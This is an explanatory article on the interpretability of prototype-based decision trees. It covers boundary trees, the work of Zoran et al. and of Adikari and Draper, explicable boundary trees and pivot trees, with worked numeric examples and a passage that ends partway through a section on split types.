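# Prototype-based decision trees and the interpretability of classifiers

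## What it means to follow a classifier's decision

A prototype-based decision tree is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes by comparing each one with a few stored examples arranged in a small tree. To identify a bird in a photograph, for instance, the program first compares the photograph with the example at the top of the tree. How closely the two match determines which example comes next, and the photograph's final position in the tree determines the predicted species. The stored examples, or the parts of them used in the comparison, are called prototypes because each represents many similar cases. The three main kinds are boundary trees, pivot trees and ProtoTree.

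Zoran, Lakshminarayanan and Blundell (2017), in *Learning Deep Nearest Neighbor Representations Using Differentiable Boundary Trees*, claimed that a person can follow a boundary tree's decisions, and contrasted boundary trees in this respect with other tree-based methods. The claim is harder to assess than it looks, because "follow" can mean several things, and a person may be able to follow a tree's decision in one sense but not the others.

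### Classifiers, networks and embeddings

A classifier is a function from descriptions to classes. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, writes it as $\kappa : F \to K$, where $K$ is the set of classes and $F$, the feature space, contains every possible combination of feature values. For a flower with four measurements, $F$ has four dimensions and $K$ might contain three species. For a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, $F$ has one dimension per pixel (784 for a grid of 28 by 28) and $K$ contains the ten digits. A training procedure adjusts $\kappa$ until it fits a set of examples with known classes, and the developers then count its errors on separate test examples. The definition does not require a classifier to output a reason along with the class.

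A neural network computes such a function in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and sends the results on. The last layer yields one score $z_k$ per class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the digits 4, 9 and 7 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The user can see that 4 scored highest, and by how much, but not what in the image led to that result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces this to training, which optimises for prediction and does not create a readable set of variables tied to the prediction.

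Somewhere before the final scores, the network has already turned the image into a list of numbers, its embedding (also called the latent representation). One network that Zoran and colleagues trained turns 784 pixel values into 20 numbers. Training tends to place images of the same digit close together in this new space, even when the handwriting differs, which makes it a good place to measure how alike two images are. If $f$ is the network, the learned distance between inputs $x$ and $y$ is

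$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_k \big(f(x)_k - f(y)_k\big)^2}$$

However, none of the 20 numbers has to correspond to slant, thickness or anything else a person would mention when describing a digit.

### Neighbours, trees and forests

Nearest-neighbour classification, which needs no tree, keeps all the training examples, measures the distance from a new input to each of them, and copies the class of the closest. The k-nearest-neighbour version takes a vote among the k closest. The reason for a decision is easy to understand, because the new case looks like an old one. But the method has to store every example. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Zoran and colleagues report that it stored 60,000 images and still got 5.0% of the test images wrong when it compared raw pixels. Its decisions also depend heavily on how distance is measured. If a handwritten 4 is shifted a few pixels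 to the right, many of its dark pixels land on light ones, so in raw pixels it may be further from the original image than from somebody else's 9.

In an ordinary decision tree, each internal node tests one feature and each leaf holds a class. An input's path is the sequence of nodes it passes through from the root, at the top, to its leaf. In *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning*, Cascione, Setzu and colleagues (2026) give an example for the iris data, a classic set of flower measurements. If the petal length is below 2.4, the flower is a Setosa; otherwise, if the petal width is below 1.7, it is a Versicolor; otherwise it is a Virginica. A flower with petals 5 cm long and 2 cm wide is classified as a Virginica because it fails both tests, and this is the complete explanation of the decision.

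*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) gives single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Breiman, who helped invent them, once showed a tree of court delays to a group of Colorado judges. One node split on "District N", and on the way out Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge was drawing a conclusion about the courts rather than the tree, and such conclusions can be unreliable. In Breiman's experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error.

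Breiman improved predictions by growing a forest of 50 or 100 trees, each with some random variation in how it was grown, and having them vote. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition data set, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. A forest is an ensemble, a group of models that pools its predictions, so it has no single path to read. Suppose 58 of 100 trees vote for Virginica. Each of the 58 reached that answer through its own tests and thresholds, no single tree decided the result, and the 42 trees that voted otherwise are also part of the computation. With ten tests to a path, a reader would have to go through a thousand tests for one flower and would end up with only a vote count.

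### A tree made of examples

Prototype trees justify a prediction by similarity to stored examples, as nearest-neighbour classifiers do, but reach it by a short path through a single tree. In a hypothetical boundary tree with three nodes, the root is a stored image of a 4, and its children are stored images of a 9 and a 7. To classify a new image, the procedure starts at the root, measures the distance from the new image to the current node and each of its children, and moves to whichever is closest. It repeats this until the current node is the closest or has no children, then predicts that node's label.

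| Stored example | Place in the tree | Distance from the new image |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 with an open top | Root | 3.1 |
| A 9 with a small gap in its loop | Child of the 4 | 1.2 |
| A 7 with a crossbar | Child of the 4 | 4.0 |

The new image starts at the 4. It lies closer to the 9 than to the 4 or the 7, so it moves to the 9. The 9 has no children, so the prediction is 9.

Anyone can check that a distance of 1.2 is less than a distance of 3.1, but that doesn't explain where the distances came from. If they are learned, a neural network produced them, and "it looks more like this 9 than like that 4" may not describe what the network responded to. A person looking at the two pictures would probably notice the gap in the loop, but the gap may not have affected the distances.

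### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized papers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several meanings of the word. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability is weaker and requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. In post-hoc explanation, a separate method produces an account of a model that has already been trained. Lipton included here the practice of listing the training examples nearest to an input in a network's hidden layers. A prototype tree makes much the same comparison, but uses it to reach the decision.

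Lipton applied the strict test to trees too, and a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For trees, the test can apply to a single decision or to the whole model, which can grow much faster than any path through it. A full binary tree with ten splits on every path has 1,023 splits in all, so someone who can follow each decision may still not understand the model as a whole.

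Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, used a similar distinction to argue that people making important decisions, as in bail or medicine, should use models they can read instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. The argument concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what the model computed. If a separate explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be equal to the black box, and nobody would need the black box. So the explanation has to be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model works. For example, a rule that mentions race might closely match the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, because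 both correlate with race.

Readable models can be about as accurate as more complicated ones, contrary to the usual objection. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts used to estimate the risk of rearrest from more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) later specified where this holds. In noisy tabular problems, many different models do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple, so there is no trade-off between readability and accuracy. In vision and language, where the input almost determines the right label, neural networks dominate.

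Even the tabular part is disputed. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable additive model, and explanations of the black box lost little of what the readable model would have shown. The gap is modest, and the study does not call the question settled. Rudin's concession about vision matters more for trees that classify photographs, because they still use a network to compute embeddings and replace only the last step with something readable.

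Rudin regarded even that as a real gain, because the similarities that the user sees in a prototype network are the ones that the network adds up to reach a class. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would want evidence for this, since they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They cite attention, a network component that researchers had treated as interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and they point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who could would already understand the model. Because every explanation simplifies, they prefer to ask how faithful one is, and for which inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. That seems a better standard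 than Rudin's, under which a 10% failure rate is enough to reject the whole explanation.

An explanation can also be useful to a person without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system but learn nothing about how the model works.

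Being able to predict a model's output does not necessarily make people better at using the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. In the main experiment, everyone with a model saw the same predictions, but some also saw its formula, which had either two or eight features. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model overpriced, people who could see the formula corrected it less. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note flagging the unusual apartments,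 which suggests that information overload was the cause. The participants were laypeople using linear formulas, so the results may not transfer to prototype-based trees.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it enables. They treat understandability and faithfulness as independent, and cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve human performance. The *GFGE* framework (2026) defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations, and states that none of these definitions guarantees fidelity or any benefit to the user.

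### Four conditions

Whether a person can follow a prototype tree depends on four conditions, and a tree can meet some but not others.

1. The tree is small enough to read. Rudin cites the psychologists' estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The tree that Zoran and colleagues built from all 60,000 MNIST training images kept 202 of them. That is a huge saving and still far more than anyone can hold in mind, although a single image meets only some of the 202 on its way down.

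2. The path governs the prediction. With hard routing, an input goes down one branch at each node, and the path is the whole route. With soft routing it goes down all branches with different weights, and a display of one path leaves out the rest of the sum. Even a hard path may include steps that made no difference to the result.

3. A person can see why the input counts as similar to a node. Cascione and colleagues also build an iris tree out of pivots, training examples that serve as reference cases: if a flower's similarity to one particular pivot exceeds 0.89, it is a Versicolor. A ruler settles whether a petal is shorter than 2.4 cm. No ruler settles 0.89, and the developers themselves call the interpretability of the distance a key challenge. Learned distances make it harder still, because the reader sees pictures while the routing runs on embeddings.

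4. Reading the tree helps people do something, such as catch a wrong prediction or learn to tell two birds apart. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) distinguishes evaluation with real users on real tasks, evaluation with people on simplified tasks, and evaluation by proxy, without people. A count of stored examples is a proxy. Both Zoran and colleagues and Cascione and colleagues report one, and it cannot show whether a doctor with the tree in hand would overrule the right diagnoses.

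## Boundary trees: classifying by comparison with stored examples

Boundary trees are the oldest of the three kinds. Mathy, Derbinsky and colleagues (2015) introduced them in *The Boundary Forest Algorithm for Online Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* as a fast substitute for nearest-neighbour search that could learn from examples one at a time. They mentioned transparency only as an added benefit. Two years later, Zoran and colleagues attached a neural network to a boundary tree and claimed that a person could follow the tree's decisions.

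### Storing only the mistakes

A boundary tree classifies a new input $y$ by the search in the three-digit example. Each step from a node $v$ goes to whichever of $v$ and its children is closest, until that is $v$ itself:

$$v \leftarrow \underset{w \,\in\, \{v\}\, \cup\, \text{children}(v)}{\arg\min}\; d(w, y)$$

The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back up to try another branch.

Training uses the same search. The first example becomes the root, and each later example goes down the tree as if it were a query. If the tree classifies the example correctly, the procedure discards it. If not, the example becomes a new child of the node where the search stopped. Mathy and colleagues took the idea of keeping only misclassified examples from an older method, Condensed Nearest Neighbor.

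An example can only join the tree under a node of a different class, so every edge connects examples of different classes. In a two-class problem, the classes alternate all the way down. Mistakes happen mostly near the boundaries between classes, so the stored examples collect there, which gives the tree its name. The tree has one node for each mistake made during building, plus the root.

A tree that improves as it grows therefore stores a shrinking share of the examples it is trained on. In a two-dimensional demonstration in *The Boundary Forest Algorithm* (Mathy, Derbinsky and colleagues, 2017), a tree stored 680 of the first 10,000 points (6.8%) and 2,220 of the first 100,000 (2.2%).

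### Four examples on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, the distance between two of them is their difference, and four examples arrive in the order 1 (class A), 6 (class B), 4 (A) and 5.5 (B).

| Arriving example | Search | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | The tree is empty | None | Becomes the root |
| 6 (B) | Stops at 1, the only node | A, wrong | Becomes a child of 1 |
| 4 (A) | Distance 3 from 1 and 2 from 6, so moves to 6 | B, wrong | Becomes a child of 6 |
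| 5.5 (B) | Moves from 1 to 6, then stays, since 6 is closer than 4 | B, right | Thrown away |

The result is a chain of three nodes, 1–6–4. The query 3 is 2 away from the root and 3 away from 6, so the search stops at the root and returns 1. The stored example 4 is only 1 away from the query, but it is below 6, so the search never reaches it. The predicted class is A either way, but it would be wrong to say that "3 is an A because 1 is the most similar stored example", since 1 is only closer to the query than its child, 6.

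Nobody has proved a bound on the error of this search. Chen and Shah wrote in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2018) that boundary trees lack theoretical guarantees of any sort, and their February 2025 revision keeps the statement.

If the same examples arrive in the order 4, 6, 1, 5.5, the tree is smaller. The 4 becomes the root and the 6 becomes its child. The 1 stops at the 4 and the 5.5 moves to the 6. Each has the same class as the example it reaches, so neither is added to the tree. The query 3 now returns 4.

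Both trees put the border between A and B at 5, so they classify every number the same way, but they show different examples as the reason. Breiman had to remove 2–3% of the data to get a different decision tree with about the same error, whereas here shuffling the data is enough.

Later additions can also divert a search from earlier ones. Suppose a fifth example, 2.5, arrives at the three-node tree with the label B, perhaps because somebody mislabelled it. The search stops at 1 and predicts A, so 2.5 becomes a second child of 1. If we then query the tree with 4, which it stores as an A, the search starts at the root and compares 4 with 1, 6 and 2.5, which are 3, 2 and 1.5 away. It moves to 2.5, which has no children, and predicts B, so the tree misclassifies one of its stored examples.

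Mathy and colleagues guarantee a correct answer on a training example only immediately after their method trains on it. Training on later examples can make that answer wrong, but they found this to be rare in practice. After one pass through the data, their method misclassified less than 1% of the training examples on every data set they tried.

### Wide nodes and bad distances

A short path can still involve many comparisons, because the search compares the query with every child of each node it reaches. Mathy and colleagues capped the number of children per node, at 50 in their classification experiments, and found that search time then grew only logarithmically with the amount of data. However, the search cannot stop at a node that has reached the cap, so even a query identical to a full root has to move on to one of the root's children, all of which belong to different classes from the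 root. Zoran and colleagues describe the procedure without a cap.

Choosing the distance measure is a larger problem. Mathy and colleagues used Euclidean distance on the raw features, which gives each feature the same weight, and they warned that the method performs poorly when some features matter much more than others. On MNIST, a forest of 50 boundary trees misclassified 2.24% of the test digits using raw pixels and 1.1% using a simple hand-designed description of edge directions. In 2017 Mathy and colleagues still listed the need for a good distance measure as the method's biggest issue.

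### Training a network through the tree

Zoran and colleagues wanted a network to learn the distance. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the error must change smoothly with the weights. The search in a boundary tree prevents this, because small changes in the weights usually leave the closest node, and therefore the error, unchanged until the search jumps to a different node.

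They therefore modelled each step as a random choice in which closer nodes are more likely. If the search is at node $i$, and $N(i)$ contains $i$ and its children, the probability of moving to node $j$ is

$$p(i \to j \mid y) = \frac{e^{-d(x_j,\,y)}}{\sum_{m \in N(i)} e^{-d(x_m,\,y)}}$$

where $d$ is the learned distance. This is the softmax formula with negative distances in place of class scores. In the earlier example with three digits, the new image lay 3.1 from the 4, 1.2 from the 9 and 4.0 from the 7. The formula turns these distances into probabilities of 0.12, 0.83 and 0.05.

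The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In principle, the probability of a class would come from averaging over all possible paths, but that is expensive, so Zoran and colleagues kept only the path that the ordinary greedy search takes. They made one exception, at the last step. There they used the labels of the whole last group of nodes, each weighted by its probability, and not just the label of the winner. The score for class $c$ is then

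$$P^*(c \mid y) = \underbrace{\prod_{\text{earlier steps}} p(i \to j \mid y)}_{A} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sum_{\substack{k \,\in\, \text{last group} \\ \text{class of } k \,=\, c}} p(\text{last step to } k \mid y)}_{B_c}$$

Dividing each score by the sum over all classes gives probabilities $P(c \mid y)$. Training minimizes the loss $-\log P(c \mid y)$, where $c$ is the true class. If the image in the example is a 9, the loss is $-\log 0.83$, or about 0.19. If it is a 4, the loss is about 2.1, and the gradient update moves the image's embedding closer to the stored 4 and further from the stored 9.

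All this assumes a fixed tree, but a change in the network changes the distances, and with them the tree that the building procedure would produce. Zoran and colleagues dealt with this by alternating. For MNIST, each round went as follows:

1. Discard the old tree and build a new one from 1,000 training images, using the current network to embed them.
2. Keep this tree fixed and take 1,000 gradient steps on the network, each on a single new image.
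3. Start the next round, unless the loss has almost stopped changing.

The network was small, with two hidden layers of 400 units and an output of 20 numbers. Early trees were large because an untrained network leads to many mistakes. By the end of training, a tree built from 1,000 images stored only about 25 of them and misclassified less than 2% of the test set.

For their main comparison, Zoran and colleagues built single trees from all 60,000 training images:

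| Method | Test error on MNIST | Stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary tree, raw pixels | 11.01% | 8,536 |
| Boundary tree, embeddings from a network trained as an ordinary classifier | 5.5% | 2,906 |
| Nearest neighbour, raw pixels | 5.0% | 60,000 |
| Neural network, classifying directly | 2.4% | – |
| Boundary tree, learned distance | 1.85% | 202 |

The improvement from the first row to the last is very large, and both rows use the same tree algorithm, so the table is good evidence that a learned distance helps a boundary tree. The 5.0% error for nearest neighbour on raw pixels is well above the 3.08% that Mathy and colleagues measured. The table is also poor evidence that a boundary tree beats a well-trained network, because the network's error here is 2.4% and a later experiment with nearly the same architecture reached 1.48%.

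Zoran and colleagues could not train on larger data sets. Each image takes its own path through the tree, so each gradient step needs its own chain of calculations, and graphics processors are efficient only when they run the same calculation on many images at once. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took a network already trained as an ordinary classifier, used the outputs of the layer before its softmax as embeddings, and built a tree from 100 images. The tree kept 22 of them and had an error of 13.06%, against 9% for the network.

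### Typical digits and odd ones

Zoran and colleagues base their claim that a person can follow the tree's decisions on looking at two of these trees, the one with about 25 digits and the one with 22 photographs. They described the nodes as "either prototypical examples or boundary cases". One ordinary-looking 4 was enough to represent all the 4s, while other nodes held cropped or distorted digits.

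Zoran and colleagues made these observations by eye. They did not measure how typical a stored image was of its class, or ask anyone to use a tree to predict or check a decision. The 1.85% in the results table comes from a tree with 202 images, about eight times as many as the tree in the figure.

Their description of the nodes is probably accurate, but the storage rule alone would produce the same two kinds, ordinary digits and strange ones. The first image of each class always enters the tree, because a tree can't predict a class it doesn't yet contain. Most digits look ordinary, so most of these first images will too. Every other image is stored only if the tree misclassifies it, and with a good network the misclassified digits are mostly strange ones. The algorithm doesn't look for the most representative 4, so the ordinary-looking 4 may be a prototype only in the sense that it came first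 and the tree classified every later 4 correctly.

### The path cancels out of the training signal

The formula for the class score seems to train the network on the whole path. Adikari and Draper (2018), in *Efficient learning of neighbor representations for boundary trees and forests*, noticed that it doesn't. The factor $A$, which contains all the earlier steps, is the same for every class, so it disappears when the scores are turned into probabilities:

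$$P(c \mid y) = \frac{A\,B_c}{\sum_{c'} A\,B_{c'}} = \frac{B_c}{\sum_{c'} B_{c'}}$$

Suppose the new image in the digit example had come to the 4 from a node above it, by a step with probability 0.6. The scores for 9, 4 and 7 would shrink to about 0.50, 0.07 and 0.03. They add up to 0.60, and dividing by 0.60 brings back 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05. If the earlier step had a probability of 0.99, the final numbers would be the same. (Adikari and Draper's version of the formula leaves the label of the parent node out of the last group, but the cancellation works in the same way.)

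The path still selects the last group of nodes, and therefore the distances that enter the loss, but the earlier steps add nothing to the training signal. If an image takes a wrong turn near the root, the gradient has no term for that turn, and the network learns only from comparing the image with the nodes at the end of the wrong branch. The image may still take a different turn later, because one network embeds all the images and every round starts with a new tree. The missing signal matters less in a shallow tree, where the group at the root is often also the last group.

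A class probability from this formula does not reflect how close the earlier choices were. An image might take one branch at the root by 0.51 to 0.49 and still end up with a probability of 0.99 for its class. A user who saw only the 0.99 would not know that the image nearly went to a different part of the tree.

In a 2018 seminar report at Heidelberg University, Benedikt Kersjes pointed out another gap in the derivation. With more than two classes, the last group may contain no example of the true class. That class then has a probability of zero, which makes the logarithm in the loss undefined. Zoran and colleagues don't mention the problem, so it is unclear how they handled it.

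### Training without a tree

If only the last group matters, the network may not need a tree during training. A tree saves search time only when it holds many examples, and Adikari and Draper observed that the trees built in training were tiny, often with fewer than 30 nodes. They replaced the tree with a flat collection they called a boundary set, which follows the same storage rule. The method compares each new example with every member of the set and adds it if its nearest member has a different class.

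The loss then uses all the members. For a training image $y$, the probability of class $c$ is the total weight of the members of that class:

$$P(c \mid y) = \sum_{k:\ \text{class of } k\, =\, c} \frac{e^{-d(x_k,\,y)/\sigma}}{\sum_m e^{-d(x_m,\,y)/\sigma}}$$

The constant $\sigma$ controls how sharply the weight falls off with distance. Because the calculation has the same form for every image, a graphics processor can handle many images together, which made training much faster.

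Adikari and Draper argue for keeping only boundary examples, rather than comparing each image with its nearest neighbours, because the nearest neighbours make the problem too easy. An image well inside its class has neighbours of the same class on all sides, so the prediction is already confident and the network has little left to learn from it. Boundary examples give a less confident prediction, which the network can improve only by pushing the two classes further apart.

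The flat set is only for training. Afterwards, Adikari and Draper used the trained network to build an ordinary boundary tree from all 60,000 training images, and tested that tree. They did this for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a harder data set of clothes, shoes and bags in the same format. They also trained two versions of the older method. One treats the embeddings of the stored images as constants when it calculates the gradient, and the other also propagates the gradient through them.

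| Training method | MNIST error | MNIST nodes | Fashion-MNIST error | Fashion-MNIST nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no tree | 1.48% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Through a tree, stored embeddings constant | 2.23% | 220 | 14.2% | 505 |
| Through a tree, stored embeddings trained | 1.71% | 46 | 10.9% | 31 |
| Through a boundary set | 1.52% | 29 | 10.3% | 26 |

Adikari and Draper believed that Zoran and colleagues had used the version with constant embeddings. The tree sizes are consistent with this, at 220 nodes for that version and 202 for Zoran and colleagues' tree. But Zoran and colleagues wrote that they propagated the gradient into the stored samples, which sounds like the other version. The two versions also used different values of $\sigma$ (1 with constant embeddings, 60 in the other), so the drop from 220 nodes to 46 may not come entirely from the treatment of the stored images.

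The boundary set did at least as well as either tree on every measure, so the tree was unnecessary for learning a distance that suits trees, as Adikari and Draper had suspected. With only 29 stored images, it is hardly necessary for classification either. A computer can compare a new image with all 29 almost instantly, and this would always find the closest one, whereas the greedy search may not. At this size, the tree's only remaining use is to give a person an order in which to look at the images.

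### How much of the work the network does

The small trees look like an achievement of the tree method. Most of the credit should go to the network.

Each node in a boundary tree after the root is a training image that the tree misclassified, so the tree's size gives the number of mistakes made while building it. On raw pixels, a tree with 8,536 nodes misclassified 8,535 of the 59,999 images that arrived after the root, or 14%. With the learned distance, the tree made 201 mistakes, or 0.3%. With a network trained on boundary sets, it made 28, nine of which were unavoidable because they were the first images of the other nine digits. Before the final tree was built, the network had already grouped the training images of each digit so closely that almost any one of them could represent the digit.

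In an extreme case, Zoran and colleagues trained a network on artificial data, with points from two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The network separated the crescents into two clusters, and the resulting tree had two nodes and made no errors on the training or test data. The tree makes only one comparison. The network does the difficult part, which is separating two shapes that curve around each other, and a reader can't learn from the two stored points how it does this.

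Adikari and Draper's plain classifier and their embedding network have the same layers up to the 20-number embedding. Leaving aside constant terms, these layers contain 481,600 weights, and the classifier uses another 200 to turn the 20 numbers into ten class scores. The boundary tree replaces those 200 weights with 29 pictures, but the other 481,600 are as unreadable as before.

A small tree can also mislead, as Fashion-MNIST shows. Its tree had 26 nodes, fewer than the 29 for digits, but got 10.3% of the test images wrong, against 1.5% for digits. Adikari and Draper's explanation is that a higher test error need not mean a more complicated border between the classes. The storage rule suggests a more specific explanation. A tree with 26 nodes made only 25 mistakes on 59,999 training images. The network had fitted those images almost perfectly but did not handle new ones nearly as well, and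 the tree's size reflects only the fit to the training images. Someone who looked at the 26 stored images would have no reason to expect so many errors on new ones.

One result in the MNIST table complicates this account. When Zoran and colleagues built a tree on embeddings from a network trained as an ordinary classifier, it had 2,906 nodes and an error of 5.5%, although the network itself, with a comparable architecture, had an error of only 2.4%. Evidently, an embedding can separate the classes well enough for the network's last layer but still work poorly with Euclidean distance. The last layer can give some numbers in the embedding more weight than others, while Euclidean distance weights them all equally. So it matters that the network is trained specifically for distances, even if that training doesn't need to go through a tree.

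But a good enough classifier doesn't seem to need training for distances. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Shared Deep Learning Models via Explicable Boundary Trees*, built ordinary boundary trees on top of LeNet-5, a standard digit-recognition network with an error of 0.56%. Without this training, the trees averaged 263 nodes and had an error of 1.02%.

The embedding was the output of the network's softmax layer, which consists of the ten class probabilities. In that space, two images are close together if the network gives them similar probabilities, whatever they look like. Two images classified as 9 with probability near 1 are almost 0 apart, while an image classified as 9 and one classified as 4, each with probability near 1, are about 1.41 (the square root of 2) apart. So when a tree built in this space shows that a new image is closer to a stored 9 than to a stored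 4, it only restates the network's classification alongside example images.

The trees of Zoran and colleagues, and of Adikari and Draper, are not quite as circular, because their embeddings have 20 dimensions that don't correspond to classes. Still, those embeddings are trained only to separate the classes. A path through one of these trees shows which stored images the network embeds close to the new one. This can reveal mistakes, but it doesn't show which similarities led the network to place the images close together.

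### Choosing better examples for the reader

Wu and colleagues also tried to make the trees more useful to look at. They had in mind a company that shares a network with customers but can't release all its training data, and wants to disclose a few examples that show where the network's borders between classes lie. They thought ordinary boundary trees were unsuited to this. Every edge joins examples from two classes, but both examples can be far from the border, like the 1 and the 6 on the line. A reader then sees many differences between them and can't tell which ones matter.

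Their remedy, the explicable boundary tree (EB-tree), controls the order in which training examples arrive. The procedure sorts the examples by distance from the border of their class and starts with the closest. After storing an example, it searches that example's nearest remaining neighbours for one from the class the network ranked second for the stored example, and tries that neighbour next. This favours short edges between examples that are hard for the network to distinguish, such as a 6 and an 8 that differ only slightly.

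The new order also made the trees smaller and more accurate. On MNIST, the EB-tree had 102 nodes and an error of 0.59%, compared with 263 nodes and 1.02% for the ordinary trees. On CIFAR-10, it had 119 nodes and an error of 7.23%, compared with 392 nodes and 8.54% for the ordinary trees and an error of 7.10% for the network. The order of arrival therefore has a large effect even when a good network supplies the distances. Zoran and colleagues had reported that the effect fades as the embedding improves. That may be true of accuracy, but someone reading the tree cares about which pictures it contains.

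Wu and colleagues then ran a pilot study with ten people who had no background in machine learning. For each of 100 test images from each data set, participants saw ten paths through the tree and chose the one that gave them the most insight into the network's decision. They chose the real path 97% of the time for digits and 96% for photographs. But seven of the ten paths were random walks from the root, and many of those must have ended at an image of something else, so participants could have rejected them by checking whether the last picture resembled the test image. Two others were slight modifications of the real path and presumably harder to reject. Still, the task tests whether people can pick the most plausible path, and a person could do that without being able to predict anything about the network.

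A second exercise came closer to testing understanding. Participants looked at pairs of stored images from either side of the border between 2 and 7, and nine of the ten said they now understood how the network distinguished the two digits. Their theory was that a 2 needs a long enough horizontal stroke at the bottom. Wu and colleagues picked four test digits to check this, and the network classified all four as the theory predicted. From the border between birds and airplanes, participants concluded that the network would misclassify birds with raised wings as airplanes, and it did so for both photographs that Wu and colleagues chose. Six hand-picked images are far too few to confirm either theory. A stronger test would have participants predict the network's output on a random sample of images, and would compare their accuracy with that of people who had never seen the tree.

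## Pivot trees: splitting on similarity to chosen cases

A boundary tree keeps the examples it misclassified while growing, so its contents depend partly on the order in which the examples arrived. The algorithm that builds a pivot tree has all the training examples from the start and searches them for the cases that make the best splits. Cascione, Setzu and Guidotti (2024) introduced the method as PivotTree in *Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection for Decision-Making Models*. They wanted to bring the readability of decision trees to images, text and time series, where a single feature, such as one pixel, means little to a person.

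A pivot tree has the same shape as an ordinary decision tree, with two branches at each internal node, but each test compares the input with one or two stored cases.

### How the tree grows

Training takes five steps:

1. Compute the similarity $s$ between every pair of training examples and store the results in a matrix.
2. At the current node, find a discriminative pivot for each class. This is the example of that class whose similarity to the other examples best separates the classes.
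3. Find a descriptive pivot for each class as well. This is the example with the highest total similarity to the other members of its class at that node.
4. Pool these pivots, choose the best split that the pool allows, and send the training examples down the two branches.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in each branch until the tree reaches its maximum depth, which the developers choose from two, three and four.

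"Best" refers to information gain, the usual criterion for decision trees. If a split divides the examples $X$ at a node into a left group $L$ and a right group $R$, the gain is

$$\Delta = I(X) - \frac{|L|}{|X|}\,I(L) - \frac{|R|}{|X|}\,I(R)$$

where $I$ measures how mixed a group is. A common choice is the Gini impurity, $I = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the group. A group with a single class has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two classes has 0.5.

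Suppose the examples are numbers on a line, with 0, 5 and 6 in class A and 8, 9 and 16 in class B. A smaller distance means a higher similarity.

| Example | Distances to the As | Distances to the Bs | Total distance to its own class | Gain of its best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A) | 0, 5, 6 | 8, 9, 16 | 11 | 0.50 |
| 5 (A) | 5, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 11 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 6 (A) | 6, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 10 | 7 | 0.25 |
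| 8 (B) | 8, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 8 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 9 (B) | 9, 4, 3 | 1, 0, 7 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 16 (B) | 16, 11, 10 | 8, 7, 0 | 15 | 0.50 |

The descriptive pivots are 5 and 9, which lie in the middle of their classes. The discriminative pivots are 0 and 16, the two most extreme examples. The tree might then use the rule "if the input is within 7 of 0, it is an A", which classifies all six examples correctly, but the case the reader sees is the least typical A in the data.

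Cascione and colleagues point out that a split on a single pivot always uses a discriminative one, because the method chose those pivots for their gain. The descriptive pivots do not affect the splits in this version of the tree, but they are still useful as a set of typical cases or as input to another classifier. The cases in the nodes are chosen because they separate the classes. They may not be representative, even though the developers motivate the method by saying that people decide by recalling a few representative cases.

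### Three ways to split

The original method had one kind of split. In July 2026, Cascione and colleagues added two more, partly to make the comparisons easier to interpret. If $x$ is the input and $p$ and $q$ are pivots, the three tests are:

$$\text{threshold:}\quad s(x,p) \ge \beta$$

$$\text{weighted sum:}\quad \omega_p\, s(x,p) + \omega_q\, s(x,q) \ge \beta$$

$$\text{proximity:}\quad s(x,p) > s(x,q)$$

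Training sets the threshold $\beta$ and the weights $\omega_p$ and $\omega_q$.

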